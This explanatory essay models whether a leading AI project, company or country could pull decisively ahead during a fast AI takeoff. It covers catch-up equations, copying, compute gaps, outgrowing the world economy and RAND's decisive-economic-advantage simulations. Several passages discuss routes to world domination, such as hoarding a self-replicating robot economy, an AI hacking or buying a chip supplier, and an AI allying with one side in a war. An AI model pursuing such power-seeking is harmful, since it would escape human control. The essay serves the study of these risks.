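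The essay argued that a project could stay that far ahead mainly because secrets wouldn't leak 10 to 100 times as fast, since people would still work in much the same companies and governments and use much the same internet. Investors wouldn't become 10 to 100 times as impatient either. DeepMind had lost money for years while its parent company covered the losses, and a leading project could likewise live on investment for a few years without selling anything that would reveal its methods.

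In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet", using public research but keeping their own discoveries secret. One of them starts a year ahead, but spying, leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo thought this lead could still be decisive because he equated six months at the new pace with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That range looks like a mistake, since ten to a hundred times six months is 5 to 50 years. The lower end of the corrected range is well short of the 30 years he thought a project would need.

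Christiano objected that hoarding technology is expensive. Companies let others use their technology because customers pay for it, and they use the money to develop more. If AI were making the whole economy grow very quickly, a project that refused to sell would soon be poor compared with those that sold, and so would its backers. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could get round this by taxing the booming economy and spending the money on a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he was much more doubtful that a company could.

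A few months after publishing the essay, Kokotajlo noticed that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The mistake matters most when projects share their work. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which he wrote in 2021, describes a leader that makes 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. In his analogy of two cars on a motorway ramp, the public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between them, which represents the lead in ideas, grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks dramatically.

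Suppose the field finds 100 ideas a year, and a project has 300 ideas that nobody else knows. The project is three years ahead. If AI then speeds up the whole field to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months. To be three years ahead again, it would need 3,000 secret ideas, and if it adds 100 a year, the other 2,700 will take 27 years.

This reverses the essay's argument to the extent that progress is public. Kokotajlo didn't give up the conclusion entirely, though, and still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Under the gains-from-trade formula used for Hanson's UberTool, a project that makes 30% of all improvements and shares none of them grows 1.43 times as fast as everybody else. If the others double every six months,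 the project would have about a sixfold lead after three years. That is much smaller than the thousandfold leads of a fast takeoff, and whether it is decisive depends on what the project can do with it.

### Does copying speed up as much as invention?

Kokotajlo returned to leaks in a 2025 exchange with Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. He argued that if China were making progress at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers would still take about as long as they do now to buy a Chinese product, take it apart and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Automation would also close some of the usual leaks. A company whose researchers are all AIs has no staff who can defect or talk to a spy, and a project with much better AI should be harder to hack.

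Davidson didn't see why inventing something should speed up more than copying it. A copier starts with clues, such as the product itself or a public demonstration, and can use AI to follow them up. He agreed that spying and hacking would become less important, but guessed that they account for only a small part of how technology spreads. In the case of o1, rivals had probably benefited more from what OpenAI sold and published.

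Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different rivals. Kokotajlo had in mind a leader with superintelligent AI and a follower with only human engineers, while Davidson assumed that both had powerful AI. Kokotajlo accepted that if the leader and follower had similar AI, copying might speed up almost as much as invention. A follower six months behind would fall between these two cases. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write, when the leader was making algorithmic progress at 100 times the human pace, a project six months behind would not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers.

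The catch-up equation shows why this matters so much. Take the example in which copying was stronger and the lead settled at 3.2-fold, and make invention ten times as fast, so that g and s both rise tenfold:

| Speed of copying (d) | What happens to a twofold lead |
|---|---|
| Ten times as fast | Settles at 3.2-fold, ten times as quickly as before |
| Five times as fast | Grows by 0.83 doublings a month, without limit |
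| No faster | Reaches about 285-fold in three months |

In this example, copying has to become more than five times as fast to prevent a runaway lead. The threshold is fivefold rather than tenfold because copying started out twice as strong as feedback.

Davidson also thought that leaders would want to sell their AI. AI that can do any intellectual work is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries. For instance, American companies would compete to sell their AI to German manufacturers, who would then make the new machines themselves. Kokotajlo expected the leader to keep its best AI for itself and sell the second-best.

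Davidson eventually conceded that followers with worse AI might well be too slow. He estimated that in a takeoff like that of *AI 2027*, a six-month lead would be worth about a millionfold in effective compute, which he thought might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and also much smarter. But once software approached its limits, followers would have AI nearly as good as the leader's, and they would still have time to copy the leader's factories and robots if those took years to build. Kokotajlo doubted that the leader would leave them alone for that long.

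Their remaining disagreement was therefore mostly about timing. The o1 case slightly favours Davidson on this point, because OpenAI's rivals already had good AI researchers and plenty of chips. The case gives little idea of what would happen if one side's researchers were AIs that the other side couldn't match.

### Could a follower use the leader's own model?

Parker Whitfill, a co-author of the compute-bottleneck study, has raised a simpler objection. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and take the lead without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

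The follower could rent the leader's model as a researcher and have it design experiments and write code, which could help far more than distilling it. Renting it this way lowers s in the equation, because the leader's progress also speeds up the follower. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' output to develop competing models, but this restriction is hard to enforce when the work is ordinary programming.

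The usual reply is that leaders may not release GPT-8. They could keep their best general models for internal use and sell weaker ones, or ones that are very good at only a few things. They could also limit how much work outside customers can buy, especially if automated research needs most of the available chips. Companies already hold some things back, as OpenAI does by not showing the full reasoning of its reasoning models.

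Withholding a model only delays the follower, so the length of the delay matters. Suppose the leader releases each model three months after starting to use it, and a follower needs another three months to build something equally good with that model's help, which puts the follower six months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is only twice as capable as the follower, and few companies would give up much revenue to keep that lead. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and waiting another month before each release would double the lead again. The incentive to withhold models gets stronger as progress speeds up, if the leader can afford the lost revenue.

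Followers can also manage without access to the leaders' models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback if American companies delayed or restricted access to their best models. This would hurt independent Chinese laboratories most, while large technology companies have valuable data of their own. The prediction is plausible for training data, but less reassuring for a follower that was renting a model as an AI researcher and has no comparable replacement.

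### What if laboratories share their improvements?

Sharing might help the whole field more than it hurts the leader. Burtsev extends his reproduction number to several laboratories that learn from one another. If each improvement at a laboratory leads to 0.7 further improvements there, the laboratory's gains fade on their own, from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49. But if there is a second laboratory of the same kind, and each improvement at one also leads to 0.5 at the other, their combined gains grow from 1 to 1.2 to 1.44 and keep growing.

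Burtsev simulated three networks:

| Network | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open network | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.4 |

In the closed network, the leading laboratory is exactly at the threshold where its gains sustain themselves, and it and the others share little. In the open network, every laboratory is below the threshold, but strong sharing takes the group as a whole above it. The open network gets from AGI to superintelligence in less than half the time the closed network takes, even though it puts in 20% less effort and waits longer for each improvement to feed back. Global competition reaches AGI first because of its greater effort, but then falls behind the open network because its rival blocs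 share less.

Burtsev chose all of these settings to illustrate how different mechanisms work, and nobody has measured how strongly one AI laboratory's improvements speed up another's research. The three networks also differ in several ways, so the simulations don't isolate the effect of openness. The open network could easily have come last if its sharing had been weaker.

A project that stops sharing its discoveries keeps rivals from using them, but if rivals respond by doing the same, it loses the benefit of their work. It might end up making a larger share of the field's progress while the field as a whole slows down. Fast progress across the field doesn't require any one project to be far ahead.

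### Could a rival with more compute overtake the leader?

A leader with better software may face a rival with more chips. If a project's growth rate is proportional to the square root of its compute, a rival with ten times the compute grows 3.2 times as fast. If the leader doubles every six months, the rival doubles every 1.9 months, and the leader's advantage shrinks by 0.36 doublings a month. At that rate, a 64-fold lead (six doublings) disappears in about 17 months.

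More generally, if growth is proportional to compute raised to the power q, a rival with k times the compute catches up after

D × log₂(R) / (k^q − 1)

where D is the leader's doubling time. The answer is very sensitive to q:

| Exponent (q) | How much faster the rival grows | Time to erase a 64-fold lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 46 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 17 months |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 8 months |
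| 1 | 10 times | 4 months |

The square root is an assumption, as it was in Gan's model. Epoch observes that most notable advances in language models, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from organisations with a lot of compute, which suggests that compute helps research. But these organisations could also afford the best researchers, so we can't infer the exponent from this pattern.

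The gap between American and Chinese companies offers a rough check. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. If American companies in general had a tenfold compute advantage, the square-root rule held, and nobody copied, a doubling time of 4.6 months in the United States would imply about 14.5 months in China, and the American lead ratio should have grown more than threefold every year. Instead, Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023.

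One explanation is that q is well below 0.5, and another is that copying makes up the difference. For a lead to hold steady at seven months, or 1.5 doublings, the catch-up equation requires d to exceed s by about 0.1 a month. That rate would halve a gap in seven months if nothing else changed, and it is plausible given how quickly rivals reproduced o1. But the calculation relies on comparing one large American company with two small Chinese ones, so it can't establish either explanation.

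If the compute-rich rival also copies at that net rate, it erases the 64-fold lead in 10 months instead of 17.

There is a bigger problem with the 17-month figure, which is that it ignores the leader's better AI. A leader with 64 times the rival's software and a tenth of its chips can still run 6.4 times as much AI research labour. If each project's growth rate is also proportional to its own capability raised to the power a, the rival gains on the leader only if

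R^a is less than √k

If the leader has a 64-fold lead and ten times as much compute, the rival catches up only if a is below about 0.28. With Forethought's median values, a is 0.05, and the rival would catch up in about 20 months. If a were 0.5, the leader would grow 2.5 times as fast as its rival, and the lead would widen.

A small lead is much less secure. If the leader is only three times ahead, it stays in front only if a exceeds about 1.05, which would take extraordinarily strong feedback. A project with few chips therefore needs to build a large lead before its better-equipped rivals react. In his exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo imagined Israel starting an intelligence explosion six months ahead of the United States with 5% of the world's compute, then withdrew the example because he thought the Americans, with more than ten times as much compute, would catch up quickly.

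The leaders in software currently also have the most chips. Epoch expects export controls and limited Chinese chip production to keep the gap between American and Chinese AI from narrowing much over the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run. It also notes that companies with more compute can run more copies of their best AI as researchers, so their lead could widen even if the ratio of chips stays the same.

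## How large a lead would it take to outgrow or dominate the world?

A project can be far ahead of its nearest rival and still be small compared with everyone else put together. Suppose it has ten rivals, each with the same resources as the project. If it is 64 times as capable as each of them, it has 64 of the 74 units of total capability, or 86%. If it is only 2.9 times as capable, roughly the American lead over China in effective compute, it has 2.9 of 12.9 units, or 22%. AI developers are also only a small part of the world economy, so outgrowing the world takes much more than outgrowing other developers.

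### The share calculation

Suppose a project has a share s of the world's resources and becomes m times as productive with them as everyone else is with theirs. It produces m × s, and the rest of the world produces 1 − s. The two are equal when

m = (1 − s) / s

A project with a budget of a billion dollars a year faces a world economy of over $100 trillion. Its share is less than one part in 100,000, so it would have to become over 100,000 times as productive as everyone else, which takes about 17 doublings. Larger actors need much less:

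| Actor | Share of the world economy | Productivity needed to match the rest | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project with $1 billion a year | 0.001% | 100,000 times | 17 |
| Project with $100 billion a year | 0.1% | 1,000 times | 10 |
| Project with $1 trillion a year | 1% | 99 times | 6.6 |
| Country with a twentieth of world output | 5% | 19 times | 4.2 |
| United States | 25% | 3 times | 1.6 |

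The required head start is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. If capability doubles every 4.6 months, the billion-dollar project would have to be more than six years ahead of the whole world, and the hundred-billion-dollar project almost four. If it doubles every month, they would need leads of about 17 and 10 months. These figures assume that output rises in proportion to capability. If output rises only with the square root of capability, the required leads double.

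Producing as much as everyone else combined is also a low bar for dominance. To produce 90% of the world's output, a project would then need to increase its own output ninefold, which takes about 3.2 more doublings.

Christiano made a similar comparison in 2014, in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's reading group. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. In the later discussion, he added that even this increase would turn $1 billion into $10 trillion, only about 9% of the new world total. He wrote that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

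The calculation treats all resources as interchangeable, which they aren't. A company that becomes 10,000 times as productive at writing software can't grow 10,000 times as much food, and the price of software would fall long before the company sold 10,000 times as much of it. But the calculation also holds the project's resources fixed, whereas a very productive project could quickly buy more.

### Does domination take most of the world's output?

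High output is only one way to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. A participant in Grace's reading group, diegocaleiro, made this objection to Christiano's figure. A project might need to overpower only a small, well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It might also steal wealth faster than the rest of the world could create it.

Christiano replied that the project would have to be better at theft than everyone else. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which also takes a lot of people and equipment, so a company that became economically dominant would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with seizing other people's. He accepted that a sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but he expected the world to be better prepared by the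 time human-level AI looked close.

Another participant offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as a precedent, since a few hundred men with better technology twice defeated empires of millions. Others pointed out that the Spanish also had help from disease, captured leaders and many local allies. Kokotajlo answered years later that an AI could have allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war. That is a fair reply, but the conquests are still a poor guide to how large a technological lead has to be, because we can't separate the effect of Spanish weapons from everything else.

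The group also discussed whether the United States could have dominated the world while it alone had atomic bombs. One sceptic noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge amount of territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have crippled it. Grace thought American domination was plausible, but noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world. A small group within it would have found it hard to take control.

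Nuclear weapons have made it much harder to turn wealth into domination. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country, because both could retaliate. So even a project with most of the world's output would need a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces or defend against them.

To dominate the world, the AI system would also need to act as a single agent. Grace pointed out that copies of an AI could together be far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, if different people controlled different copies. Most technologies have spread through society in this way.

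### Could a small project suddenly become a large one?

Christiano thought the most realistic route for a small project was an abrupt change in what resources are worth. Suppose a company owns 0.01% of the world's resources, most of it in AI research capacity. If people suddenly realised that this capacity mattered more than almost everything else, the company's share could jump to 90%. That would require its holdings to become about 90,000 times as valuable relative to everything else.

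This would work only if the change were fast and unexpected. If investors saw it coming, they would buy into the company or build their own research capacity, and the company's share would be much smaller by the time the change was complete. Christiano thought such a surprise was not too likely, and that clearer communication about AI would make it less likely. Investors already put a high price on AI companies, which leaves less room for surprise, though a private breakthrough could still surprise them.

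A project could also gain power through trade. Grace doubted that choosing between selling a technology and hoarding it would be hard, since one option would probably be obviously better at the time. She suggested that the inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret in the hope of taking power alone. In his exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo described how a company might do both. It would sell profitable products such as drugs, films and software, and spend the money on raw materials and labour. It would use these to build robots and factories that could build more of themselves, while keeping that technology private. Once its robot economy was large enough, it would no longer need customers.

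### How many years of progress is a six-month lead?

Some people convert a lead into years of ordinary progress instead of comparing output. Christiano compares a 12-month lead in AI to having aeroplanes 30 years before anyone else, which implies that progress is about 30 times as fast as it was in the early twentieth century. Kokotajlo assumes progress is 100 times as fast, so a six-month lead equals 50 years of military progress. At Christiano's speed, six months would equal 15 years.

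The difference between a 15-year lead and a 50-year lead matters because Kokotajlo thinks a 20-year lead in military technology has arguably been enough over the past century for a country as small as Israel to defeat one as large as the United States. He suggests 40 years for anyone who finds 20 hard to believe. Only the 50-year lead exceeds these figures.

Both conversions assume that every step in making a weapon speeds up, not just the research. Having aeroplanes 30 years early gives a country a military advantage only if it also has the factories to build many of them, along with fuel, airfields and trained pilots. Kokotajlo explicitly assumes that industry speeds up along with research. He expects the leader to be converting factories and producing advanced robots while its rival is still working on its first.

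Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years: four for research, three for experiments and testing, and three for building factories and producing it in quantity. If AI makes research 100 times as fast, testing 10 times as fast and factory work 5 times as fast, the whole process takes 0.04 + 0.3 + 0.6 years, or a little over 11 months, which is only about 11 times as fast as before. A six-month lead would then put the leader's designs 50 years ahead at the old pace, but its armed forces would be only about five years ahead.

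Kokotajlo replies that superintelligent AI might work out most of the theory in advance, run only the experiments it needed, and run them in thousands of laboratories at once. He thinks the chance that it could develop something like self-replicating nanotechnology within three months is between 5% and 50%. If it did, ordinary factories would hardly slow it down.

The historical comparison is also weaker than it looks because a technological lead may not protect against a large nuclear attack. In 1960 the United States had about 18,000 nuclear warheads. A small country with the weapons of 2010 would have had far better aircraft and missiles, but it couldn't have counted on stopping an attack on that scale. A 50-year lead is decisive only if it includes a good enough defence and the leader can produce enough of it in time.

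### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

In his 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson asked whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow the rest of the world without war. He set military questions aside. He later accepted that leaving out nuclear deterrence was an oversight, though he thinks a country with a huge economic advantage would probably find a way around deterrence eventually.

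His argument applies the head-start formula to whole economies. Suppose one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, which puts the larger country about 14 years ahead. If AI can do both intellectual and physical work, a country can invest its output in more workers, who produce more output, so growth keeps accelerating. If both countries follow the same accelerating path and the leader stays 14 years ahead, it will be seven doublings ahead by the time output doubles every two years. Its economy will then be 128 times as large as the follower's and produce over 99% of their combined output.

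Trade complicates this because the follower doesn't have to grow alone. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, everyone else could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can pull away.

He considers this achievable. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States' share would rise from a quarter to 73%. China's could similarly rise from a fifth to two-thirds. The United States and its main allies already produce just over half of world output. The British precedent is weak evidence that one country could rise this much, since Britain started from a tiny share and took four centuries. The case for a bloc of allies doesn't depend on that precedent,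 but the allies would have to trust one another. If 51 out of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25.

Cutting off trade would reduce output, since no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that everybody's output might temporarily fall to a third of its previous level. Recovering from that takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year but only 11 days if it doubles every week. In a fast enough explosion, a country might well accept this temporary loss to gain a permanent advantage.

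The objection he takes most seriously is that followers could copy the leader's technology. He tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks such an effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, or perhaps from a small group that had seized power.

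A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could stay ahead after its technological lead ended. But a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the solar system. Davidson leaves open whether the first country to arrive could claim nearly all of it.

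### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, such as machines, factories and buildings. He estimates that this capital is worth about $400 trillion in total, so a company spending $1 trillion a year couldn't simply buy a majority of it. It would need robots and factories that could quickly build more of themselves.

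Suppose a company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. Growing from $1 trillion to $400 trillion takes 8.6 doublings, so its capital would have to double about once a month. Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AI becomes able to do all human work. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

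Davidson later decided that this estimate was too pessimistic, because the important deadline comes later, when rapid improvement in software runs out and rivals can catch up. By then the company would have much better AI and would have had more time to develop its robots. He now thinks that perhaps the most plausible scenario is one where the company has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that double in about a month and then speed up. Reaching $400 trillion takes 10.6 doublings, so to get there within six months, each doubling would have to take about 13% less time than the one before. Davidson still thinks the company probably wouldn't manage it.

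Existing suppliers are a further obstacle. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. A leading AI company could grow much faster with their help, but they could demand a large share of the profits. If the leader were six months ahead, ASML could refuse its offer, wait, and work with the second-placed company instead.

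Kokotajlo doubted that this would stop a company with superintelligent AI. He said it could hack ASML, buy it, hire away its staff, or pay ASML's suppliers to work for the AI company instead. Davidson replied that companies like ASML already guard against theft by keeping secrets offline and in people's heads. ASML also built its factories with many years' worth of its suppliers' output, so even a far more efficient competitor would need many months to replace it.

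In a race measured in months, a delay of that length could use up the whole lead. But ASML's bargaining power depends on having a second buyer. Davidson agreed that a leader able to hold back its rivals for years, for example by sabotage, would have a massive advantage, because suppliers would gain nothing by waiting.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

The most detailed attempt to work out when an economic lead would become self-reinforcing is *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), by an economist at RAND, an American policy research organisation. It models a race between a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or a bloc. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if feedback in the economy keeps widening its lead until nothing the follower can feasibly do would restore the balance in time. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, this doesn't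 imply that the leader could force anyone to do anything.

The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower:

- **x** is the gap in technology, or how good each side's AI is.
- **z** is the gap in deployment, or how widely each side uses AI in its economy.
- **h** is the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centres and power.

All three are natural logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0 means that the two sides are level and a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. With y as the gap in income, the equations are

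rate of change of x = φ + λ₁x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)

rate of change of z = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × (z − h, if positive)

rate of change of h = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The first term in each equation is a temporary advantage that gives the leader its head start. The three λs describe how each gap changes by itself. A gap with a negative λ closes as the follower catches up, and a gap with a positive λ grows faster the larger it gets. The other terms connect the gaps. Using AI more widely helps to improve it (β), better AI gets used more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). τ limits the leader if it tries to use more AI than its hardware can run.

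Suppose the leader's AI is twice as good as the follower's, and ignore everything in the first equation except λ₁. If λ₁ is 0.1, the gap on a log scale doubles every seven years, so the leader is four times ahead after seven years and 16 times ahead after 14. If λ₁ is −0.14, the gap halves every five years, so a twofold lead shrinks to 1.4-fold in that time. Like feedback minus copying in the simple catch-up equation, λ₁ determines whether the gap grows or shrinks, and how fast.

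The model has four cases, depending on whether hardware is scarce and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity:

| | Enough hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast investment** | A lead widens if technology feeds on itself, or if technology and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough | Scarcity slows the leader, but a lead can still widen if income pays for new hardware fast enough |
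| **Slow investment** | The same conditions apply, but the income gap takes longer to open | Income, hardware, technology and slow investment can all reinforce one another after a delay |

With enough hardware, a lead can run away even if λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, as long as

βρ > λ₁λ₂

If both λs are −0.2, the lead grows only if βρ exceeds their product, 0.04. It therefore fades when β and ρ are both 0.1 (βρ = 0.01) and grows when both are 0.9 (βρ = 0.81). Sytsma calls a growing lead of this kind a development flywheel, and it doesn't require recursive self-improvement. When hardware is scarce and investment is fast, the equivalent condition is βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ). If it holds, the leader pulls away by spending its extra income on hardware.

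The speed of investment mostly affects how soon the leader reaches its full income advantage. Capital accounts for 30% of output in the model. If the gaps in technology and deployment add up to 1, the leader's income is 2.7 times the follower's once investment has adjusted. If investment is slow, the ratio starts at about 2.0 and rises toward 2.7.

### How often does the lead reach a hundredfold?

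Nobody knows the true values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each and drew the values at random from wide ranges:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Self-feedback in technology (λ₁) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| Self-feedback in deployment (λ₂) | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| Self-feedback in hardware (λ₃) | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| Learning from deployment (β) | 0 to 1 |
| Effect of technology on deployment (ρ) | 0 to 1 |
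| Effect of scarce hardware (τ) | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Investment of income in hardware (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| Productivity of AI compared with human workers | 1 to 16 times |
| Yearly depreciation of capital | 7% to 12% |
| Initial advantages (φ, ξ and ψ) | 0 to 1 a year |

The initial advantages lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. A 24-month advantage would put the leader about seven times ahead on each measure.

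In 51% of the simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In another 28%, the lead was unstable but hadn't reached a hundredfold, and the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years. In the remaining 21%, the two sides converged.

A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely:

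| Length of initial advantage | Hundredfold gap with fast investment | Hundredfold gap with slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

But about 20% of simulations converged, however long the advantage lasted. The strength of the feedback determined whether a lead ran away, and the head start affected how large a runaway lead became.

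Advances in technology sped up further advances in 1,942 of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap. Investment in hardware drove the gap in another 80, and the development flywheel alone did so in only two, because a leader that spreads AI quickly tends to run short of hardware. Simulations with self-reinforcing technology also reached a hundredfold gap sooner, after about ten years on average.

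These percentages depend heavily on the range for λ₁. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the simulations, and a positive value almost guarantees an unstable lead. About 78% of the simulations with a positive λ₁ reached a hundredfold gap, compared with fewer than 6% of those with a negative one. The 51% is therefore not an estimate of how likely such a gap is. For someone who thinks copying will outpace self-improvement, the figure of under 6% is more relevant.

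The upper limit of 0.50 is also shaky. Sytsma started from estimates that AI software doubles every six months and that automated research would make progress about four times as fast. He then assumed that half of this progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The result is the amount the gap would grow each year, but the model uses it as the rate at which the gap compounds. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

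### Can the follower still respond?

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. In "full-stack denial", it restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research, investment and use of AI. In "ecosystem containment", it tries to stop other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap:

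| Policy | Technology feeds on itself | Technology doesn't feed on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |

When advances in technology sped up further advances, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if the follower started early, roughly twice as often as when it waited for a fivefold gap. Without that feedback, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, so a short delay mattered less.

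The low success rates in the first column partly reflect how Sytsma defined the policies. λ₁ can be as high as 0.50, and even strong denial lowers it by only 0.06, so it usually stays positive. A policy that stopped the leader's automated research altogether, if one existed, would do much better. The figures in the second column come from only about 80 simulations.

The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, so a shortage of people never limits the gains from adding more AI. If some work still needed people, more AI would add less to output for as long as people remained important, and an income gap might open more slowly. Sytsma finds that this wouldn't necessarily prevent a decisive advantage. He also assumes that each side keeps control of its AI and that copying doesn't get easier as the gap grows. If copying did get easier, a runaway lead could level off at a very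 large but finite size.

In this model, the two sides don't trade apart from flows of capital, so no supplier like ASML can hold out for a better deal or sell its machines to the follower.
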